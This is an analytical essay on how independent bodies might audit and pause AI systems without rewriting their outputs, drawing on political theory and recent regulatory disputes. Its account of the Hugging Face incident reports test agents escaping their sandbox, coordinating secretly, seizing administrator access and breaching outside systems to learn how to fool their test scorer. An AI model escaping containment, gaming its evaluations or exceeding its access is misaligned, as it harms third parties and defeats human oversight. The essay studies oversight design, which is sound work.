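# Independent oversight of AI: bodies that can audit and pause without taking control

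## What oversight bodies for AI are, and the two ways they fail

An oversight body for AI is a person or institution that watches an AI system, or the company that builds it, on behalf of other people, without building or running the system itself. Examples include government testing centres, non-profit groups that examine new models before release, and committees of company directors with a duty to oversee safety. Oversight bodies attracted much more attention in the second half of 2026, after AI agents being tested at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

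The basic argument for such bodies is that AI companies know far more about their systems than anyone else does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, found that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, test and safeguard their most advanced models. They know even less about systems that companies use only internally. Some of this secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets, but the secrecy also means outsiders must take a company's word on safety while the company is under commercial pressure to move fast.

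How much power an overseer should have is harder to settle, and different uses of the word "control" confuse the discussion. Here it means deciding what an AI system says or does in place of the people who build and run it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines it more broadly, as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop or constrain the action while that can still alter the outcome. An oversight body could have a good deal of control in this broader sense without ever deciding what an AI system says or does in place of its builders and operators.

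### Models, systems and the companies behind them

An AI model, the trained core of a product, is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. An AI system is one or more models plus what a company builds around them so that people can use them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

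An output is whatever the system produces, usually text, an image or computer code. Some systems, known as agents, can also use tools such as a web browser and pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, so their outputs include actions on other people's computers.

The developer is the company that trains the model, and the deployer is whoever puts a system to use. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT. A shop that runs a customer-service chatbot on another company's model is only a deployer. The distinction matters to an overseer handling a complaint, because the fault may lie in the shop's instructions to the chatbot rather than in the model.

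### Where someone can intervene

Suppose a person asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together. Somebody could affect the answer at six or more points, most of them long before the person types the question.

Training comes first. In pre-training, a developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images and sound through the model. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, often by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. A developer could leave certain medical material out of the data, or reward the model for sending people to a pharmacist. Either choice shapes the weights, so it affects every product that uses the model.

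Developers also write rules of behaviour for their models. Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct for public comment in September 2026, and Rosenbacke and colleagues list its four constraints: a model must never resist correction or shutdown, expand its scope without authorisation, adopt goals that nobody gave it, or hide its reasoning from human auditors. A written rule has no effect until someone trains or instructs a model to follow it. But one sentence can then govern millions of conversations, so the rules are a convenient place to start for anyone who wants to shape what a model says.

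The developer or deployer can also give a model instructions at run time, by placing a text called the system prompt in front of every conversation to tell the model how to behave in that product. OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that a model's propensity to compromise computer infrastructure during a hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software. OpenAI ran this test itself and reported the combined effect of the prompt and the software, so the result does not show how much the prompt does alone. It does show that an overseer who examines only the bare model may learn rather little about the product, and vice versa.

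Safety filters are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block material they classify as harmful. A filter could stop the answer about medicines from reaching the user after the model had produced it.

Release is the decision to let other people use the model. If a developer keeps the weights and offers access over the internet, it can withdraw the model later. Once it publishes the weights for anyone to download, nobody can recall them, so an overseer who wants to halt the release has to act beforehand. Companies also use models internally before release, or without ever releasing them, and a check at public release misses that use.

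Finally, someone could correct or withhold a single answer, perhaps after a complaint. This affects only one user, unless the correction becomes a rule for all similar questions, which makes it a change to the instructions, the filters or the training.

A person with the authority to halt a release or a training run can do so without changing the model, whereas intervening in the rules, the prompt or the filters nearly always changes what the system will say.

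### Who does the watching now

Today's overseers fall into three kinds: company committees and trusts, private evaluators, and state agencies.

One company body, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, provides some oversight of the developer from outside the board of directors, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies. Such arrangements are uncommon. Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored above 25% on having a board risk committee with explicit responsibility for AI safety, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. These scores measure written policies, and practice may be better or worse.

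Private evaluators, also called independent evaluators, are outside organisations that test AI models or review a developer's safety practices. One example is METR, a non-profit research organisation that tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a more demanding system, in which outside auditors would use secure access to unpublished company information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its systems and practices with agreed standards. The aim is to end reliance on companies "grading their own homework". California has moved some way towards this. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the state's governor signed a law in September 2026 that sets standards for independent verification organisations, which are private evaluators that a state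 recognises or licenses to check AI developers.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates AI systems for the United States government under voluntary agreements with developers, including, as of May 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, points out that CAISI describes itself as the industry's main point of contact within government, which is an unusual role for an independent examiner.

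All these examples depend partly on the company's consent. Anthropic set up its own trust, METR tests models because developers give it access (often under contracts that evaluators hope to renew), and CAISI works by agreement with companies.

### When an overseer can only advise

A body that depends on consent and can only advise may be ignored. Rosenbacke and colleagues think this is normal for outside oversight today, because at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. Hatheway makes the same complaint about a plan the White House was considering in May 2026, under which officials would review new models without necessarily being able to block their release. She argues that review without consequences is not meaningful oversight.

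An oversight body that can only advise can still influence customers, journalists and legislators by publishing its findings, and a good argument sometimes changes a decision by itself. Rosenbacke and colleagues would rather know how many decisions changed after a challenge than how many were stopped. But advice works only if someone with the power to act chooses to follow it, and a company that fears falling behind its rivals always has a reason to carry on.

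The Hugging Face break-in showed what can happen when the only people able to stop an AI system work for the company running it. In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI escaped their sealed environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems without human direction. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own network until 19 July, six days after the main intrusion had ended. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that it did not then know who was responsible.

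OpenAI's technical report dates the first warning to late May, when an internal team saw an agent gain internet access it should not have had and exchange messages with other agents through a shared software store. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. The store crashed on 4 July under the load from agents. The next day staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the store and took it offline. They restarted the tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had a new message board running. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs. OpenAI concedes that some of the signals should have triggered an earlier response, and adds that the leaders who handled the July alarm did not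 know about the message board or understand what the messages meant.

OpenAI asked outside investigators to examine the incident afterwards. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks. They were looking for ways to fool the program that scored the test, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

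The three investigators, two from METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research, took no payment and saw over a thousand unredacted transcripts. But they had only six days on OpenAI's premises between them, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from what they published. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The company's own investigation and planned remedies were out of scope. The investigators' report therefore explains much more about the agents than about the company. METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, and The Decoder lists the access these would need, including staff interviews and the ability to run the models involved.

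It's hard to be sure whether an outside body with the power to halt the tests would have prevented the break-in. Such a body would have needed to see the June alarm and judge it differently from the staff on call. Better monitoring inside the company might have been enough. OpenAI later found that its existing system for monitoring the models' written reasoning, which it had not switched on for these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule is sensible, but OpenAI wrote it and can withdraw it.

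The case for outside oversight became urgent mostly because the harm fell on Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage, so a check before public release would not have covered it. Anthropic had similar incidents. It searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three, later four, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of real organisations. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who give these figures, also cite a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly, which concluded that people's success in stopping the OpenAI incident offers no assurance that they can keep control of more capable systems.

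### When an overseer can dictate

One response is to give overseers much more power, up to the power to order changes in what an AI system says. This would make them hard to ignore, but it would also give them influence over what a very large number of people read.

OpenAI says ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly active users, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). If each user is a different person, that is about one in seven people alive. *OpenAI*, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz's interview with ChatGPT's consumer product lead Adam Fry, reports that 200 million of those users arrived within two months, and that people now put about a fifth as many search-like queries to ChatGPT as to Google. They ask about their health, their money and other people. A body that could rewrite ChatGPT's instructions could change the answers to such questions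 for all of these users within days, and users could not tell from an answer who had decided its wording.

OpenAI already has power over ChatGPT's outputs, and nobody elected it, which is a large part of why people want overseers. But a user who distrusts ChatGPT can try a rival, whereas a public body's order could bind every developer at once. An overseer can also be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the companies it oversees, or some other interest, instead of the people it was set up for. Whoever captures a body with power over outputs gains that power, whereas capturing an adviser only leads to bad advice. A body with that power is also badly placed to judge the outputs, because it helped to write them.

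There may be room for something in between. An overseer could have the power to inspect, with access to systems, records and people and the right to report what it finds. It could also have the power to pause training, release or use for a time, without changing the system. But the law could forbid it to rewrite a system, whether by changing the outputs, instructions, filters or training itself or by dictating the changes to the developer. Would such a body be strong enough that companies could not ignore it, and could anything keep its power to pause from becoming a power to dictate?

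## Inspecting, stopping, setting conditions and rewriting

Suppose a company is about to release a new chatbot, and an oversight body suspects that the chatbot gives dangerous medical answers. The body's options depend on which of four powers it holds: to inspect, to pause, to set conditions or to rewrite.

The power to inspect would let the body ask the chatbot a thousand medical questions, read the company's test results and interview the engineers. The body could then publish a finding that one answer in ten is wrong, but the company could still release the chatbot unless somebody acted on the finding.

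The power to pause only lets the body take the chatbot out of use for a time. The company may build a better chatbot to get the pause lifted, but the body doesn't choose what the new one says.

An oversight body sets a condition when it demands a change before allowing something to start or resume. For example, it might block the release of an AI model until fewer than one in a hundred of the model's medical answers are wrong. The company decides whether and how to meet the condition.

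A body that can rewrite a chatbot, either by making the changes itself or by dictating them to the company, can get any chatbot that it can describe and the company can build.

A little notation makes the differences clearer. Let X be the set of chatbots that the company is able to build, and let x be the one it wants to release. An overseer that can only pause chooses between x and nothing. An overseer that can set conditions picks out a part of X, call it C, and the company then chooses between nothing and any member of C. An overseer that can rewrite picks a member of X itself. So a condition can be anything from a mild restriction to an order. If C contains nearly all of X, the company barely notices. If C contains a single chatbot, the overseer has in effect written it, and the company keeps only the right to release nothing, which is worth little once it has paid for the training. (An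 overseer that can pause again and again, for any reason, may reach the same point by bargaining.)

Rosenbacke and colleagues use "control" in a broader sense that requires a capacity to stop, so warning, auditing and publishing do not amount to it. The supervisor they propose for each AI company would have a short published list of things it may halt: starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting agents act outside a sealed test environment. This report counts all three as pauses, and they would give the supervisor no say over the wording of individual answers. The paper's comparison with banking also includes conditions. A bank supervisor can freeze a product, which is a pause, but it can also require the bank to raise more capital, which is a condition.

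### Why amending counts as making

Montesquieu distinguished stopping from rewriting in 1748, in *Of the Laws Which Establish Political Liberty, with Regard to the Constitution*, part of his *Spirit of the Laws*. He separated the power of resolving, which is the power to ordain something by one's own authority or amend what others have ordained, from the power of rejecting, which is the power to annul what someone else has resolved.

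Amending belongs with ordaining, even though an amendment can be tiny, because a chamber that can amend a tax bill clause by clause may end up with a law that nobody else proposed. Likewise, an overseer that edits a company's instructions to its chatbot one sentence at a time may end up with a set of instructions that the company never proposed.

Montesquieu thought that hereditary nobles would be tempted to pursue their own interests, especially over taxation, where others had most to gain by corrupting them. So he let them reject tax laws but not make or amend them. A corrupt chamber with only this power cannot vote itself money. Similarly, allowing an AI overseer only to pause limits what anyone gains by capturing it, but a company that did so could still use it to delay a rival's release.

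If releasing an AI model is unlawful until a regulator approves it, that regulator has more power than one that can only halt releases, because it can stop a release by doing nothing, or by having too few staff to read the application. Montesquieu adds that a person who can reject may also approve, but that approval only declares that he does not intend to reject. This is true only when the overseer must act to stop something.

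Legal theorists disagree about how far the power to reject a law differs from the power to make one. Michel Troper, a French legal theorist, points out that in the England Montesquieu describes, a law needed the consent of the commons, the nobles and the king, so the king's veto made him part of the legislature. Troper thinks this is why the king could restrain the two houses, since someone who merely carries out laws is subordinate to those who make them. But Raymond Carré de Malberg, an earlier French jurist, thought that someone who can only refuse a law is resisting the lawmakers and so takes no part in lawmaking.

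Troper seems right about the English king, who could refuse any law for any reason. Anyone proposing a law had to consider what he would accept, so his preferences could shape laws he never wrote. An overseer of AI with the same power would be a co-author of every release. If the law instead fixes the grounds for a pause in advance, a developer whose chatbot is nowhere near meeting any of them has no reason to consider what the overseer would like the chatbot to say.

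Montesquieu might have disliked a power to pause AI systems. He thought the legislature should be able to examine how the executive had carried out the laws, but not stop the executive from acting. He argued that executive action has natural limits and mostly consists of momentary operations. He blamed the tribunes of ancient Rome for "infinite mischief" because they could halt executive business as well as legislation.

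His argument applies quite well to an AI agent in the middle of a task, because halting an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records could do more damage than letting it finish. The argument applies poorly to a chatbot that will answer questions for months, because the decision to release it is more like a standing rule than a single act.

### Offices that could only forbid

Rome's tribunes are the best-known historical model for an overseer that can stop an action without rewriting it. The office dates from 493 BC, after the plebeians, Rome's common people, walked out of the city in a dispute over debt. A tribune could forbid an act of a magistrate or the Senate, but only if he was there in person. He had no army, but the plebeians had sworn an oath to protect him and could lawfully kill anyone who laid hands on him.

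Rousseau, in *The Tribunate*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), describes a version of the office that has no share in making or executing the laws. He thinks this makes it more powerful: "while it can do nothing, it can prevent anything from being done." The real tribunes could also propose laws, and from 376 BC two of them vetoed the election of magistrates until the old ruling families agreed, in 367 BC, to open one of the two consulships to plebeians.

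Rousseau thought that such a body could hardly be too weak, but that even slightly too much strength would upset the whole state. It becomes tyrannical when it takes over the executive power it should only restrain, or sets aside the laws it should protect. The ephors of Sparta, magistrates who watched over its kings, eventually killed one of them. In Rome the tribunes gradually gained power, which the emperors then used to protect themselves. The Senate gave Augustus the tribunes' powers in 23 BC, and later emperors routinely took them. This is a bad precedent for AI oversight, because a veto meant to protect ordinary people passed to the ruler it should have restrained.

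Rousseau's remedy was to suspend the tribunate for periods fixed by law, short enough that abuses could not take hold in the meantime. He reasoned that a magistrate who takes office after a gap starts with the powers the law gives him, not those his predecessor had built up. He admitted that no government had tried this. The flaw for AI is that a developer could schedule its riskiest training run for the gap. A legislature might get much of the benefit by making the overseer's powers lapse every few years unless it votes to renew them.

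The German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte took the idea further in the 1790s. He proposed a body, named after the Spartan ephors, that the people would elect directly to watch the government without governing. Fichte's ephors could not overturn a particular decision, because that would mean judging the case themselves. They could only suspend the whole government, by declaring everything it did from then on void. The people would then assemble to decide whether the government or the ephors were right. Fichte hoped that the ephors would never need to use this power if they had it.

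His reasoning suggests that the power to stop a whole system may give an overseer less control than the power to stop part of it. An overseer that can switch off only a chatbot's answers about vaccines has more say over particular answers than one that can only take the whole chatbot offline. But an overseer may never dare to use such a drastic power, and the company will know that.

Hegel, in *On the Scientific Ways of Treating Natural Law* (1803), argued that Fichte's scheme could not work. If a government and its overseers, the ephors, can coerce each other, either one side is stronger and the weaker cannot restrain it, or they are equal and everything comes to a standstill. Fichte had tried to avoid this by leaving actual power with the government and giving the ephors only a possible power, for emergencies. Hegel objected that a government with all the actual power can ignore the ephors'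 declaration. It can also claim, with as much right, that the ephors have betrayed the public, since they are private individuals just as ministers are. Hegel did not trust the assembled people to settle the matter either, calling them a mob with no education in public life.

Fichte came to agree with much of this. In 1812 he still thought his principles correct, but he gave up the ephorate as impractical. He wrote that nobody could check the ephors and that a government would try to suppress them at the start. He put more hope in public opinion, which warns governments wherever people can speak freely. Arrese Igor, in *Moralidad y Estado en la filosofía política de Fichte* (2018), finds a further inconsistency in the original scheme, which works only if the ephors are virtuous even though Fichte wanted a theory of law that did not depend on morality.

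Hegel's objection is weaker against an overseer of companies than against an overseer of the state. If a body orders an AI company to halt a training run, it may be backed by courts that the company does not control and that can fine the company or enforce the order, whereas Fichte's ephors had only the crowd behind them. But Hegel's description does fit voluntary oversight that the company can end, because the company runs the computers and can decide for itself that the overseer has gone too far. It also fits an overseer that tries to stop a government's own use of AI.

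### Negative legislators and editors

Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist who helped draft his country's 1920 constitution, applied similar reasoning to courts. He called a constitutional court a "negative legislator" because striking down a law has the same effect as repealing it. He did not consider the court a second parliament, because it can only remove laws that conflict with the constitution, not choose among countless possible laws as a parliament can. Kelsen therefore warned against putting vague words such as "justice" into a constitution as standards for judges to enforce, because they would let a court strike down almost anything it disliked. For the same reason, "unsafe" on its own would be a poor ground for pausing an AI system.

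Kelsen also noticed that when a court strikes down a law that had replaced an older one, the older law may come back into force, as Austria's constitution came to provide. The court then puts one law into force as well as removing another. Stopping an AI system raises the same issue. If a company withdraws one version of its chatbot, another will probably replace it by the next day, and it matters whether the company or the overseer picks the replacement.

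The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit describes the power to object in friendlier terms. He argues that in a democracy the people should be both authors and editors of what their government does. They act as authors when they elect lawmakers, and as editors when they contest particular decisions before an impartial body, such as a court or an ombudsman. This editorial power is closer to a right to force a hearing than to a veto. Pettit does not want each citizen to have a veto, because that would make government impossible.

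Real editors do several different things, which complicates the comparison. An editor who declines an article has stopped it. If she returns it with a note that the fourth paragraph needs evidence, she has set a condition. If she changes that paragraph herself, she has rewritten the article, and Montesquieu's definition covers even small changes.

An editor can rewrite a text just by cutting it. Removing "not" from "do not take these medicines together", for example, reverses the advice. Lawmakers face the same problem with vetoes. Political scientists have generally considered a president who can veto parts of a bill more powerful than one who must accept or reject the whole, although studies of American states have found no consistent effect on how much governors get their way. A pause should apply to a whole training run, release or use, because letting an overseer block only the parts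 it dislikes gives it a way to rewrite.

### Sorting the hard cases

On these definitions, the main ways of intervening in an AI system sort as follows.

| What the overseer does | What it decides | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a warning in its own name | What the public knows | Inspect |
| Recalls a model for a time | Whether anyone uses the model | Pause |
| Recalls a model and names its replacement | Which model answers people | Rewrite |
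| Keeps a product offline until it passes a safety test | A result, but not the method | Condition |
| Orders a particular filter setting | Which questions go unanswered | Rewrite |
| Requires a warning on the sign-up page | What the company tells new users | Condition |
| Requires a warning inside each answer | Part of what the system says | Rewrite |
| Edits the system prompt | How the system behaves in that product | Rewrite |
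| Blocks one answer because of its content | What one user reads | Rewrite |

Blocking a single answer is the most debatable entry. Montesquieu would probably call it rejecting, since the overseer annuls something and puts nothing in its place. But an answer is to a chatbot roughly what a clause is to a bill. An overseer that could block answers one at a time could remove all those that criticised the government and leave the flattering ones, without writing anything itself. Some answers, such as a working recipe for a nerve agent, do need blocking, but the developer can do that. If the overseer doubts that the developer will, it can pause the product.

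Whether a demand about a filter is a condition or rewriting depends largely on its wording. Many filters score how dangerous each message looks and block any that score above a threshold. An order to lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 is rewriting, because it determines which questions the system will refuse, including harmless ones from chemistry students. A demand that the product stay offline until outside testers can no longer extract the recipe is a condition, because the developer could retrain the model, change the filter or drop chemistry altogether. But if only one filter would pass the test, the condition amounts to an order to install it.

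A legislature may well be right to require a warning label on an AI model, as many do on cigarette packets, but requiring the warning to appear inside the model's answers is a form of rewriting. The model itself is untouched, but the overseer is writing part of every answer and could use the same power to insert a misleading sentence instead of a true and useful one.

Recalling a model is a pause only if the recall is temporary and the company chooses what, if anything, replaces the model. A permanent recall is a ban, which exceeds a power to pause even though it changes no wording. Rosenbacke and colleagues count the ability to reverse a system as part of control, and people often want a dangerous release reversed. A power to pause is enough if reversing means taking the new model down, but an order to restore last month's model would put the overseer in the position of Kelsen's court when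 it brings back an old law.

Editing the system prompt is the clearest case of rewriting and the most tempting one in an emergency. It takes almost no work, has a quick effect and doesn't change the model's weights, so an engineer can undo it in minutes. But until it is undone, whoever made the edit is deciding what the system says.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act mixes several of these powers. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, makers of such systems, including software that screens job applicants, will have to design them so that people can oversee them in use. Those people must be able to understand the system and watch for faults, which is a form of inspection. They must be able to decide not to use it, or to pause it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The safe-state requirement partly addresses Montesquieu's worry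 about interrupted operations. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output. A recruiter who disregards the software's rejection of an applicant has only prevented it from taking effect. If she then invites the applicant to an interview, she has replaced the rejection with her own decision, which Montesquieu would call resolving.

This power is harmless in her case because she works for the organisation that uses the software and hiring is her job. An outside body with the same power could decide who gets hired. Article 14 is therefore a poor model for an oversight body, except for the stop button, which an outside body could order the company to press.

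## The case for overseers that may not rewrite outputs

An engineer can often fix a chatbot's dangerous answer in minutes by editing the system prompt, so a law that forbids an overseer to do the same needs good reasons. The argument for such a law has four premises. First, whoever can alter the outputs of a widely used system can steer its users. Second, altering outputs is easier to hide than pausing the system. Third, an overseer that writes part of a system judges its own work when it audits that system. Fourth, when two parties shape an output, it is hard to hold either responsible for it.

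Steering and concealment are mainly worries about an overseer that abuses its power. Self-review and blurred responsibility would trouble even an honest one.

### Altering outputs steers users

In the early hours of 14 May 2025, someone changed the instructions of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. For several hours, Grok kept bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, even in answers to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a podcast that asked about a baseball player's statistics. xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated company policy. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company also said that the change had bypassed its code review,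 and that it had reversed the change and would add checks. The Decoder (2025) points out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

One edit can therefore change what a chatbot tells all its users, though they may not believe it. Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* cites one AI developer's finding that consumers accept outputs without further fact-checking more than 90% of the time. But accepting a draft birthday message unchecked is very different from accepting medical advice unchecked, and we can infer little about either from a single average. The argument requires only that some users act on some answers, since even a small fraction of a billion users is a lot of people.

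Governments think AI outputs are worth influencing. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers of services to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of state power. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it and correct the model, for example by further training. The Chinese government justifies these duties on grounds of national security and the public interest. The measures also require steps against discrimination, so a single set of rules protects users and also protects the government from them.

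In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that allows US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. He argued that developers had sacrificed accuracy to ideology, citing among other examples a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in its images. Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025) quotes him as saying that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models."

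The order is milder than the speech. It covers only federal purchases and states that the government should be hesitant to regulate what models do in the private marketplace. Developers may build in partisan judgments that the user asks for or can readily see, and suppliers can show openness about such judgments by disclosing the system prompt or similar documents. The order therefore sets a condition for federal purchases rather than rewriting outputs. But "neutral" is about as vague as the "justice" that Kelsen wanted to keep out of constitutions, and the only ideology the order names as an example is diversity, equity and inclusion. An agency can also charge a supplier the cost of removing a model that breaks the contract. A company that doesn't want to maintain two versions may sell the government's version to everyone.

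Five months later, Trump objected to state governments doing something similar. His December order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), directs officials to identify state laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs". It gives the example of a 2024 Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he argued might force models to produce false results to avoid treating protected groups differently.

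Colorado passed its AI law to prevent bias in important decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. The law never expressly required anyone to embed an ideology, as Moriarty notes in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026). But xAI sued in April 2026, claiming that the law compelled developers to build in the state's preferred viewpoints, and the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. A judge stayed enforcement on 27 April with the agreement of the state's attorney general, according to LexBlog. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement that drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and takes effect in January 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group that supports state AI laws, thinks the change may leave little or nothing to decide in xAI's lawsuit.

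By then the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, was also acting on the December order. In July 2026 the agency published a proposed policy statement arguing that a company may be deceiving consumers if it distorts a system's outputs for undisclosed ideological ends, and that federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's where they conflict with it (FTC 2026). The National Consumer Law Center replied in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that the FTC wrongly assumes that removing bias makes a system less accurate.

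Making a system treat groups more equally can make it more or less accurate, depending on the system. Suppose a bank trains software on old decisions that turned down black applicants who would have repaid their loans. Correcting that bias makes the software better at predicting repayment. But if two groups repay at different rates, perhaps because their incomes differ, forcing equal approval rates can make the predictions worse. People disagree about what to do in that case, and an overseer that could rewrite the software's outputs would decide for everyone who uses it.

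One might object that an overseer has no unaltered outputs to spoil, because a chatbot's answers already reflect its developer's choices of data, rewards and instructions. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a critique by the law firm ZwillGen, argues that the FTC's proposal misunderstands both how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means. If someone always shapes the outputs, the objection goes, there is little reason to worry about an overseer shaping them too.

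I think the objection damages the phrase "truthful outputs" more than it damages the premise.

If every chatbot reflects somebody's choices, it matters who makes those choices, and only a public body could impose the same choice on every developer.

### Alterations are easier to hide than stops

Everyone who tries to use a chatbot finds out when an overseer has taken it offline, but if someone changes its answers, users see only the changed version.

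heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that users themselves noticed the strange answers in the Grok incident. They noticed because the edit was so clumsy that it put South African politics into conversations about baseball. A careful edit would affect only relevant questions, and only some of the time, so the incident doesn't show that users would notice one.

Suppose a chatbot recommends the first of two similar medicines in 50% of its answers, and someone raises this to 53%. An outsider comparing answers from before and after the change would need about 4,400 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The outsider would also have to suspect that question and have saved the old answers. Yet if a million people ask the question, about 30,000 of them get a different recommendation. Detecting the change also wouldn't reveal the motive.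 PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* points out that the FTC has no test for telling deliberate steering from an honest mistake.

Publishing every change would help. After the May incident, xAI put Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where anyone can read them. This works for written instructions, but nobody can identify a change to a model's training by inspecting its weights. Publication also doesn't guarantee good instructions. xAI had to reverse further prompt changes later in 2025 after Grok gave racist answers.

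A company ordered to halt a training run loses money every day, so it has a strong reason to complain to a court or a newspaper, even if both the run and the order were secret. It has much less reason to complain when an official asks it to quietly soften one kind of answer, because it loses almost nothing by complying. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the FTC's proposal would make the agency an arbiter of which outputs are accurate enough, and that the proposal's vagueness invites officials to pressure developers informally (EFF, 2026).

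Moriarty reads the proposal more narrowly, as letting the FTC sue over what a company claims about its chatbot but not over what the chatbot says. A company could then build a "woke" chatbot if it disclosed this clearly. He is probably right about the legal reasoning, but EFF's worry still applies, because a cautious company may change its chatbot's answers rather than test that reading in court. The FTC took comments until 31 July and has not announced a final version.

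### Judging one's own work

Suppose an overseer dictates the setting of a chatbot's chemistry filter, and a year later someone gets a nerve-agent recipe past the filter. The overseer then has to investigate a failure that may be its own fault. For much the same reason, professional rules limit when auditors may review accounts they helped to prepare.

Policy changes make this worse. ZwillGen notes that earlier FTC guidance treated algorithmic bias as a legal risk for companies, but the December order treats state laws against such bias as a source of deception. If the FTC had written bias corrections into chatbots under the old policy, it would now be deciding whether its own corrections deceived the public.

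But regulators often judge their own work. An agency that writes a safety standard usually also decides whether the standard is working. Even an overseer that can only pause a system must decide when to lift the pause, and if the system then hurts someone, the overseer has a reason to play down the harm.

A ban on rewriting reduces self-review but doesn't end it, because an overseer that has lifted a pause has to defend its judgment of the company's product. It can still admit that it missed a fault, or that the company hid one, and demand a repair, whereas an overseer that wrote part of the product has to defend the product itself. Having different staff investigate would help in both cases, though they would still work for the body whose mistake they were investigating.

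### Two authors, one result

Companies can be vague about responsibility even when no overseer is involved. xAI did not say what had happened to the staff behind the May change to Grok's prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. If a government office had also been allowed to edit that prompt, xAI and the office could have blamed each other.

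*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) offers a simple formula for how enforceable responsibility shrinks as more parties share it. Suppose n parties share responsibility equally, and each party after the first coordinates with the rest with probability α. The share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is then αⁿ⁻¹/n. With the paper's default α of 0.95, that share is 100% for one party, just under half for two, and 13% for six. These figures come from the formula's assumptions rather than from measurement, but they illustrate the idea.

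The obvious legal answer is to make both parties liable for the whole harm, so that the injured user could sue either. A record of every edit would show who wrote which sentence.

Joint liability would compensate some people. It would work less well against public bodies, which often have immunity for policy decisions, so the user might have to sue a company that had followed the overseer's orders. A record of edits shows who wrote a sentence, but not whether that sentence caused the bad answer, because prompts, filters and training interact. If the overseer can only inspect and pause the system, the company is responsible for what the system said and the overseer for letting it stay online. Rosenbacke and colleagues would assign a named person to every such decision.

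### Small faults

A power to pause looks far too blunt for most faults. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose for one rarely used medicine, taking the whole chatbot offline would be disproportionate. The company knows the overseer won't do it, so it has little reason to fix the error quickly.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would give the overseer a ladder of responses, like the one bank supervisors have. The overseer would first ask a question, then issue a warning, and give an order only if those failed. A concern would pass from a named senior person at the company to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. Rosenbacke and colleagues say bank supervisors use the milder responses a thousand times for every order, though they presumably don't mean the number literally.

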